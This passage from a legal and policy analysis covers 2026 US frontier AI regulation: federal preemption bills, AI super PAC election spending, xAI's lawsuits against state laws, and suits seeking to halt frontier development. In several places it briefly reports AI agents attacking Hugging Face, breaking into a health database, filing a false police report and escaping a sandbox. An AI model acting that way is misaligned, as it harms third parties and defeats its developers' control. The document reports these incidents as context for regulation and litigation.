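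The override's wording reached further than Trahan's list. It covered any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, which the draft defined to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Bullock expected courts to consider what a law does in practice. In the 2012 pork case, the Supreme Court reasoned that a ban on sales worked as a command to slaughterhouses. A state chatbot law could be overridden for the same reason if a company could comply only by retraining the model, even if the law mentioned only the chatbot's operator.

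Bullock said the draft might override Idaho's chatbot safety law and would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office had said that general laws against such material would survive, but the Texas provision specifically regulates AI development. Listing the exact state laws Congress meant to replace would have avoided much of this uncertainty.

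The override would have expired three years after enactment, which Trahan's office presented as a way to keep Congress engaged. CAISI's authority would have expired at the same time, so if Congress had failed to renew the law, states would have regained their powers when the main federal regulator lost its authority. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but he thought enacting it as written would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block stronger state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

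Safety groups agreed with him about the override. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Gizmodo reported polls by the Tech Oversight Project in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed efforts to weaken state protections. Asking about efforts to "weaken" safety laws invites opposition, so the polls are better evidence of the campaign against the sponsors than of settled public opinion. The industry group NetChoice supported the overall effort but objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

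### The FRONTIER Act and two weaker bargains

Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 21 July, the same day OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors had narrowed the override over seven weeks of consultation and won the support of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

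The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes an override limited to new duties on developers concerning frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still have protected children and regulated how people use AI. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the statutes the clause targeted. The proposal was close to the like-for-like exchange that Bullock had called reasonable, though states would have lost the power to go further in those three areas.

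The July bill fixed some of the state laws' technical faults. It made the theft of model weights and loss of control reportable even if no one was hurt, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify. Its definition of a large developer also combined a spending test of $1 billion on AI over 36 months with a revenue test of only $50 million. The bill could therefore have covered a heavily funded company with $60 million in revenue, which would escape the main duties in all three states.

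Other parts of the bill were less sound. Officials could have raised the coverage thresholds but not lowered them, so they could not have extended the bill to cover a small but dangerous model. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have needed a licensed verifier to assess whether their protections were adequate. The test was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a company could have used a high estimate of the benefits to justify a serious danger.

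The Commerce Department could also have suspended the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90, with a right to a hearing and court review. Federal officials would have had no other way to restrict a model on those grounds. The department had no such procedure in June, when its use of export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model.

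Congress also had many other AI bills to consider, including one to mandate a shutdown capability (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described separate proposals from Kennedy, Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders, who wanted to ban superintelligence, and found no timetable for voting on them.

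The September negotiations had more powerful backers. Senate majority leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could have blocked the release of some models, and companies could have challenged its decisions in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws, but the senators had not published the text, so outsiders could not tell which ones. On 16 September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, safety and consumer groups urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards".

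Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, was circulating its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government would have had to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

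### Three bills that leave stronger state laws standing

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main bills on 4 December and found that none would preempt stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
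|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Federal approval before release | Binding federal standards and power to block release |

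Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Its approval requirement would be a licensing system, the kind of control the companies fighting SB 1047 most wanted to avoid.

The SAFE AI Act would go further. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which would address a weakness in release-based rules that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the computing and other resources used to develop them.

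Limits on computing would be easier to enforce than limits on growth in capability, which has no accepted unit of measurement. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of AI research. That requirement would be harder to evade than California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement.

The biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is its timing. The Commerce Department would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would not apply until September 2028.

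In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, says it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards. Her support shows that concern for states' authority can lead a Republican to support a strong safety bill as well as to oppose a federal override.

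Several things probably contributed to the turn away from preemption. The July attack made it harder to argue that state rules were unnecessary. Safety groups made the override politically damaging for Trahan, and Illinois, the strictest state, had passed its law with Republican support. But dropping the override also reduced Republican support in Congress. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking, and Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. None of the three is law, and any that this Congress does not pass will expire in early January and have to be reintroduced.

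### Election spending and the 2026 midterms

Supporters and opponents of an override also tried to influence who would sit in Congress, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate that spending with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

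Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman is another major donor. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future claimed to have raised more than $140 million. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

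| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, US Senate | Leading the Future's network: $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Texas, Chris Gober's Republican House primary | Leading the Future's network: about $747,000 for Gober by late February | Gober won the nomination |
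| Texas's 8th District, Republican primary | Leading the Future's network: about $511,000 for Jessica Steinmann | Steinmann won the nomination |

The Texas spending figures come from The Texas Tribune (2026). Estimates for the New York race vary. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $21.3 million from the two networks, out of $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. In *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, Chenoweth (2026) put the support for Bores alone at nearly $19 million.

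Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, so other state legislators could take his defeat as a warning that regulating AI might end their careers. The result is much weaker evidence of voters' views of the law, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bores lost despite Public First's larger budget. Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

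In the primaries, Leading the Future had backed 25 winners and one loser by July, with two races still to come, and every candidate Public First supported except Bores had won, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A committee can inflate its record by backing candidates who would win anyway. Shortly before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

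Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost in November. The broader swing to the Democrats explains this better than opposition to the industry's campaign against regulation, because Republicans on Public First's side lost too. Public First nevertheless called the result a "crushing blow" to that campaign. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI committees together had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. Crypto groups spent about $170 million of the combined total, so that result is weak evidence about AI policy.

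*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. From January their leaders will decide which bills reach the floor, so a broad override of state laws with no serious federal rules is now very unlikely to pass. An override could still pass as part of a bargain, because Trump can veto a strong safety bill and could demand an override in exchange for signing it. Some Democrats might accept, since Trahan and Klobuchar both worked on bills that included one. If neither side gives way, the state laws will remain the main frontier AI statutes in the United States.

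### Whether the threat changed state laws

The threat of preemption may have encouraged states to copy one another, because similar laws weaken the complaint that state rules form a patchwork. California was preparing for federal rules, since SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard. New York also fits this explanation. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after Trump's executive order, on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it to resemble SB 53.

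But the timing is weak evidence for the theory. Hochul said she objected to RAISE because it was too vague, and companies had their own reasons to lobby for California's text. In California, Wiener added the main safety provisions to SB 53 just after the Senate had defeated the moratorium, and the later cuts were a response to opponents within the state. Illinois is stronger evidence against the theory, because its legislators knew about the executive order and the White House recommendations and still passed the strictest of the three laws almost unanimously.

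The threat probably had more effect in Republican-led states, where the White House lobbied its own allies. That effect would mostly be bills that never passed, so it is hard to measure. The influence of state laws on federal bills is much easier to prove. Bullock found that the Great American AI Act took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, so a bill to override California's law would also have applied parts of that law nationwide.

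## Lawsuits against state AI laws

A company that loses in a state legislature can ask a federal judge to block the law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, sued to block three state laws between December 2025 and July 2026: a California law on training data, a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, and a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. The US Justice Department sided with xAI in the Colorado and Minnesota cases.

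None of these is a frontier safety law, and nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. But the California case is about whether a state can make an AI developer publish information about its models, and publishing information is most of what the frontier laws require.

### Why opponents went to federal court

Congress had repeatedly failed to override state AI laws, but challenging one in court doesn't require votes in Congress. A single company with a plausible constitutional claim can sue. If it asks for a preliminary injunction, a judge can block the law while the case continues, even before the law takes effect.

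To get that order, the company must normally show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm money could not repair, and that the public interest and the balance of hardships favor granting the order. Free-speech claims have an advantage because courts generally treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm. This helps explain why xAI made a First Amendment claim in all three suits.

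In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### California's training-data law

AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must say where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. Developers may give the data's size as a range or an estimate, according to Lawfare. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* notes that the law covers models released since 2022. The law has no compute threshold and does not address catastrophic risk.

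xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that the law took its trade secrets without payment, forced it to speak, and was too vague to follow. It said that consumers care how well a model performs, and that only competitors would benefit from details of its datasets.

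Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 5 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. He criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). General claims especially weaken a trade-secret argument, because a company has to show what it knows that its rivals do not. The ruling was preliminary, so Bernal has not finally decided whether AB 2013 is constitutional, and xAI can still offer better evidence.

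xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. The most important dispute there is which First Amendment test applies.

| Test | When it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law compels fully protected speech or discriminates by viewpoint | Narrow tailoring to a compelling public interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law restricts commercial speech, or compels it in a way that *Zauderer* does not cover | Directly advances a substantial interest without burdening more speech than necessary |
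| The *Zauderer* test (1985) | The law compels factual, uncontroversial commercial speech | Reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome |

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that commercial speech means speech that proposes a transaction, as an advertisement does, and that it has no economic motive to publish these summaries. California replies that AB 2013 gives consumers facts that help them choose between products, which it calls "classic commercial speech" in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

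Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a safety group known as LASST, filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The brief compared the summaries to ingredient labels and pointed out that xAI had compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. It also answered the point about motive by noting that the law can require tobacco sellers to publish health warnings even though they have no economic reason to do so.

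Accounts of Bernal's approach differ. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that he applied intermediate scrutiny, while LASST says he relied on the Ninth Circuit's *Zauderer* decisions. Both say he treated the summaries as commercial speech, the conclusion xAI most needs to overturn.

California has the better argument under existing precedent. The Ninth Circuit has held that *Zauderer* covers more than misleading advertisements, including in a 2019 case about cellphone safety notices. A more recent decision about drug companies' reports to a state agency, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), also helps California but is less secure. When LASST filed its brief in July, the Supreme Court was considering a request to put that decision on hold. LASST argued that the older decisions were enough.

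On 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's ruling. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

### How Colorado's law changed without a ruling

Colorado's SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a home or a loan. It required companies that developed or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". After lawmakers delayed it, the law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

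xAI sued on 9 April. It argued that the act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. In its complaint, xAI (2026) called the act an attempt to build "the State's preferred views" into AI systems.

The Justice Department asked to join the suit on 24 April, and the judge allowed it the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal-protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department argued that liability for unequal results would push companies to adjust their systems by race or sex. It also objected to the act's exemption for systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

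Colorado did not contest the request for a pause. Its attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for one, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the terms:

- Colorado may not investigate or punish violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.
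- xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state finishes writing rules to implement the law.
- The pause also covers any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session.

The order does not limit this protection to xAI. If xAI had won a contested injunction instead, the rest of the industry might have benefited less, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges generally cannot extend injunctions beyond the parties who sued.

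In May the legislature passed SB 26-189, which replaced much of the act. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law drops the "high-risk" category and the heavier governance duties and relies mainly on notice to consumers. It takes effect in January 2027.

This retreat began before the lawsuit. On 17 March, more than three weeks before xAI sued, a working group set up by Governor Jared Polis proposed a narrower law with the same start date. The National Law Review attributed the effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration, but legislators had already spent two sessions and a special session trying to change the act. The suit probably made delay less attractive to legislators and gave companies a pause that the legislature had not yet granted.

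Whether a law survives in court also depends partly on whether the officials responsible for it want to keep it. Colorado's leaders were reluctant defenders of the state's law. Polis and Weiser had both expressed reservations about it, and Polis had publicly supported the ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. In California, by contrast, Attorney General Rob Bonta successfully opposed the injunction.

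The Colorado case has not ended. The court record up to 16 November shows no injunction request from xAI and almost no activity since April. EPIC thinks the new law may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them. But the pause continues, so the new law could take effect in January without the state being able to enforce it. No judge has ruled on any of the constitutional claims, so the case is evidence of what a lawsuit can achieve through pressure, but very little evidence of whether other state laws are valid.

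### The Justice Department's task force in practice

*US DOJ targets Colorado after Trump urges state AI law crackdown* (Whitford, 2026) describes the Colorado filing as the Justice Department's first concrete step under Trump's directive. But the department's press statement did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force. Its complaint also left out the act's effects on other states, although Trump's order had listed interstate commerce as a ground for challenging state laws.

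In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In both cases it backed a suit that xAI had already started. The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws, due by 11 March, would have given the task force laws to challenge, but Commerce had not published it by late April.

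The Minnesota case also shows that delay can defeat a request for an injunction. The ban took effect on 1 August, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for emergency relief two days later. The judge refused on 31 July because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September he also denied a preliminary injunction, citing the delay and a lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not discuss whether the ban violated the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day.

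A company that asked a court to suspend SB 53 now would have a similar problem, because the law has been in force for 11 months. Companies have less time to challenge the other two frontier laws than the start dates suggest. Neither law applies before January 2027, but a judge could count a company's delay from the day the governor signed, which was in March for New York's final text and in July for Illinois's law.

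### How the arguments apply to frontier laws

#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment is the most serious threat to SB 53 and similar laws. The best precedent for a challenger is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of a California law that made social media platforms report how they handled certain controversial kinds of content. The court accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but held that the company's opinions about those policies and its reasons for them were not.

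SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and judgments. A model's release date and the results of a safety test are facts. A developer's assessment of catastrophic risk is partly a judgment about a disputed subject, and a developer that changes its safety framework must also publish its reasons. A challenger could argue that the state is making developers take a position on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

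The state has a good answer, because SB 53 lets developers decide what their frameworks say. A company that thinks catastrophic risks are remote can say so. Public safety is also at least as strong an interest as helping consumers compare products. SB 53 is therefore likely to survive, but its risk assessments are easier to challenge than AB 2013's lists of data sources.

Other duties are less likely to be struck down. Incident reports go to a state agency and mostly describe events, much like the drug companies' reports in *Stolfi*. Whistleblower protection regulates how a company treats its staff. But the duty to follow a published framework depends on the duty to publish one. If a court struck down the duty to publish, California would have no framework to enforce, and an Illinois auditor would lose the main document to check the company against.

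Safety groups care about this case on training data because the ruling could affect frontier AI laws. LASST argued that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would matter as much as the result. If the judges ruled only that Bernal had not abused his discretion, frontier laws would be little affected. A ruling that all compelled disclosures by AI developers face strict scrutiny would endanger the central duties of SB 53, even if AB 2013 survived. According to Transformer, intermediate scrutiny would fall between these outcomes and encourage more lawsuits.

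LASST's Ben Rashkovich expects the courts to favor California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation also thinks xAI's chance of winning is "probably pretty low", but he believes the possible damage is large enough to justify opposing the lawsuit.

A loss for California would not automatically void other states' laws. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there could find them persuasive. The appeals court that covers New York has its own precedent, *Volokh v. James* (2025), which LASST cites in support of factual disclosure rules.

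#### Interstate commerce

The Constitution limits a state's power to burden trade with other states, even where Congress has passed no law. A challenger can argue that a state law discriminates against outside companies, or that its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

The Supreme Court's 2023 pork ruling, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, makes it difficult to challenge state AI laws over their effects in other states. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because its practical effects fall mostly outside the state. They disagreed about how courts should weigh burdens against benefits, so challengers can still argue that a law's burdens on interstate commerce outweigh its benefits.

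The three frontier laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, and they are similar enough that a large company can comply with all of them at little cost. The challenge would be stronger if states imposed incompatible requirements on the same model, such as one state requiring a safeguard that another prohibited.

#### Vagueness

Under due process, a law must give fair notice of what it requires and limit arbitrary enforcement. xAI says AB 2013 is unclear about which datasets it covers and how much detail a developer must give.

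SB 53's numerical thresholds avoid some of this problem, but its definition of an incident is more open to challenge. Lawyers and state officials could not agree on whether the Hugging Face attack showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer facing a fine for failing to report such an event could reasonably argue that the law did not make clear what it had to report. That would be a defense in an individual case, but it would probably not persuade a judge to strike down the whole act, since many laws use terms such as "material" and "reasonable".

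#### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without fair payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto won protection for data it had submitted while federal law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose it.

xAI has grounds to challenge AB 2013 because the law covers models released before California passed it. xAI says that, until then, the state protected the information the law requires developers to disclose. SB 53 is much less vulnerable to such a challenge because it lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. The Illinois act likewise lets them redact the audit reports they publish.

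Even a good property claim may not stop a law, because the Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts should generally not block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation.

#### Equal protection

The Justice Department's Colorado argument barely applies to frontier safety laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 classify companies by computing power and revenue, not people by race or sex. Courts usually uphold such economic distinctions if the legislature had any rational basis for them, and concern about the cost to small companies would probably be enough of a basis.

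### Why the frontier laws have not drawn a suit

The most likely explanation is that complying is less of a burden for the companies than suing. SB 53 mostly requires what leading developers already did, and its fines are small for companies of their size. xAI published its own frontier AI framework on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013 and two days before SB 53 took effect. A short, general framework is enough to comply with SB 53, whereas xAI says AB 2013 would make it reveal commercially valuable secrets.

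Several developers also have political reasons not to sue. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois act, and a ruling against the state laws would undercut OpenAI's "reverse federalism" strategy. Opponents can wait for the Ninth Circuit to decide xAI's appeal before paying for their own case.

The Justice Department joined the Colorado case through a special right to enter equal-protection suits, but it has no similar claim against the frontier AI laws. It could argue that federal law preempts them, but Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that would do so.

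A stronger California law could change these calculations. Newsom's review recommended emergency shutdown orders and limits on recursive self-improvement, either of which could cost a developer far more than publishing a framework. The First Amendment would be a less obvious basis for a challenge because these rules would restrict what a company does with its models. However, xAI argued in Colorado that regulating a model's outputs also regulates speech. The commerce argument would be stronger than it is against SB 53, because a California order to shut down a widely used model could cut off customers in every other state.

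## Lawsuits to slow or stop frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking a judge to halt the development of new frontier models, which no legislature has done. A day later, no judge had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

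The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the online child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Public Citizen had signed the September letter asking the Senate for binding standards, so it is now working through both the Senate and the courts. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) appears alongside the group's general argument that litigation can "meaningfully slow abuses of power". Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026, leads the legal team. The team includes LASST, which supported California against xAI's challenge to the training-data law.

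### The claim under California's unfair competition law

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court stop any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice that breaks another law counts as "unlawful", so plaintiffs can use the statute to enforce rules that aren't specific to AI. Private plaintiffs can win an injunction or recover money that a company took from them, but they can't win damages.

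The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny:

- building AI that improves itself;
- trying to create AI that matches human intelligence, or superintelligence, which would exceed it;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that can slip out of their developers' control.

The hacking claim has the firmest legal basis because computer intrusion is already a crime. However, hacking laws usually require a knowing act, and courts have not settled when a company "knows" what its agent is doing. No statute bans building superintelligence, and for the broader practices the groups rely on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that unreasonably interferes with public health or the use of property. Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models*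 (2026) reports that this property includes computer systems.

California courts have applied public nuisance law to a dangerous product before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld liability against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. They settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the case began. That precedent helps the nonprofits, but the plaintiffs were cities and counties, and they won money to deal with paint already on the walls, while the nonprofits want to stop products that do not exist yet.

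### Executives' warnings as evidence

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases much of its case on statements by the companies' leaders. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the risk of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

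Plaintiffs can introduce these statements without calling the speaker as a witness, because a party's own statements are generally admissible against it. The statements also help show knowledge, which mattered in the lead paint case, and make it harder for a company that has warned of catastrophe for years to argue that one was unforeseeable.

Some of the complaint's quotations are weaker evidence than they appear. Sam Altman's remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015. The complaint also quotes a blog post he published in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded. Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, long before he had his own AI company. A court might not treat these statements as admissions by the companies now being sued. Amodei's 25% estimate is undated and isn't tied to harm from any particular model or company.

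Anthropic's registration statement for selling shares is better evidence, because companies prepare such filings with lawyers and can be liable for misleading investors in them. The complaint says that the version filed on 10 November warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. But a risk factor describes what could happen, and companies have an incentive to list every danger they can think of.

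If the strategy works, it may make companies less candid, because a developer that expects plaintiffs to quote its risk assessment in a complaint will write a blander one. SB 53 and the other state laws depend on developers describing catastrophic risks honestly.

### Standing, imminent harm and the order itself

The groups must first show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, California's Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. The groups say they diverted resources from planned work to deal with threats from the companies' models, according to the Associated Press. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

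The plaintiffs have good reason to be in state court, because the US Supreme Court was much stricter about standing in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), holding that a group cannot "spend its way into standing". The defendants may argue that an organization founded to work on AI risk diverts no resources by working on it. That argument is weaker against Public Citizen, which also works on drug prices and campaign finance, and one plaintiff with standing would probably be enough for the case to continue.

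Proving imminent harm is harder. The complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack and with agents that entered an Australian health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia police. Incidents like these make further intrusions likely. But all the examples in that opening involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the claims against the other three companies depend more on prediction. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) also reports that tens of thousands of incidents are under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of those examined so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

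The evidence is therefore strongest for the smaller harm, but only the larger one would justify the order the groups want. A judge convinced that agents will keep breaking into computers could require better containment without stopping all development. To justify a halt, the plaintiffs need evidence that a catastrophe is both likely and close. Amodei may have supplied some in September, when he said AI agents could be capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

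The order would also be difficult to write. The Associated Press describes a ban on developing or deploying new AI models, while Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes a ban on further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Read literally, the second version could stop OpenAI from retraining ChatGPT to fix a safety flaw. A judge would have to decide what counts as a new model, the problem legislators tried to solve with compute thresholds. The order also would not bind developers outside the case.

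Judges can appoint experts to supervise complicated orders, as a federal court did in 2006 when it put health care in California's prisons under a receiver. But that receiver could apply accepted medical standards, and there are few accepted standards for frontier AI safety. California courts can also decline to issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would draw them into complex policy that belongs to legislators or regulators. The defendants have a good argument that a court should decline here, since the governor vetoed SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and the state then chose to require disclosure in SB 53. The plaintiffs can reply that SB 53 never authorized anyone to release a dangerous model.

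Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Outside lawyers already doubted this kind of case, as reflected in the Law360 headline "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast". A complete halt looks unlikely, but a court could let part of the case proceed, most plausibly the claims about hacking and loss of control. The plaintiffs could then demand internal documents.

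### State officials seeking similar orders

State attorneys general can sue more easily than nonprofits, because consumer-protection laws generally don't require them to show any loss of their own. Several have also asked for limits on development.

| Plaintiff | Defendant | Limit sought | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (sued in June, filed its motion in September) | OpenAI and Sam Altman | No new models without independent guardrails | Motion pending |
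| Eight states (October) | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | No ruling reported |
| Four nonprofits (12 November) | Five companies | No new frontier models | No ruling reported |
| California (16 November) | OpenAI | An end to conduct the state considers risky | Newly filed |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed his motion in a county circuit court on 28 September. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the motion combines the limit on new models with demands about children's data, ChatGPT's use of first-person language and features that keep users talking. Uthmeier argues in the motion that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits and has "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

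An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A court order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to continue.

OpenAI announced its pause in training its most capable models days before Florida's filing, so Florida should not get credit for it. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing because its agents had escaped a sandbox again. OpenAI also mentioned the pause in a statement after the filing, which Claims Journal reported.

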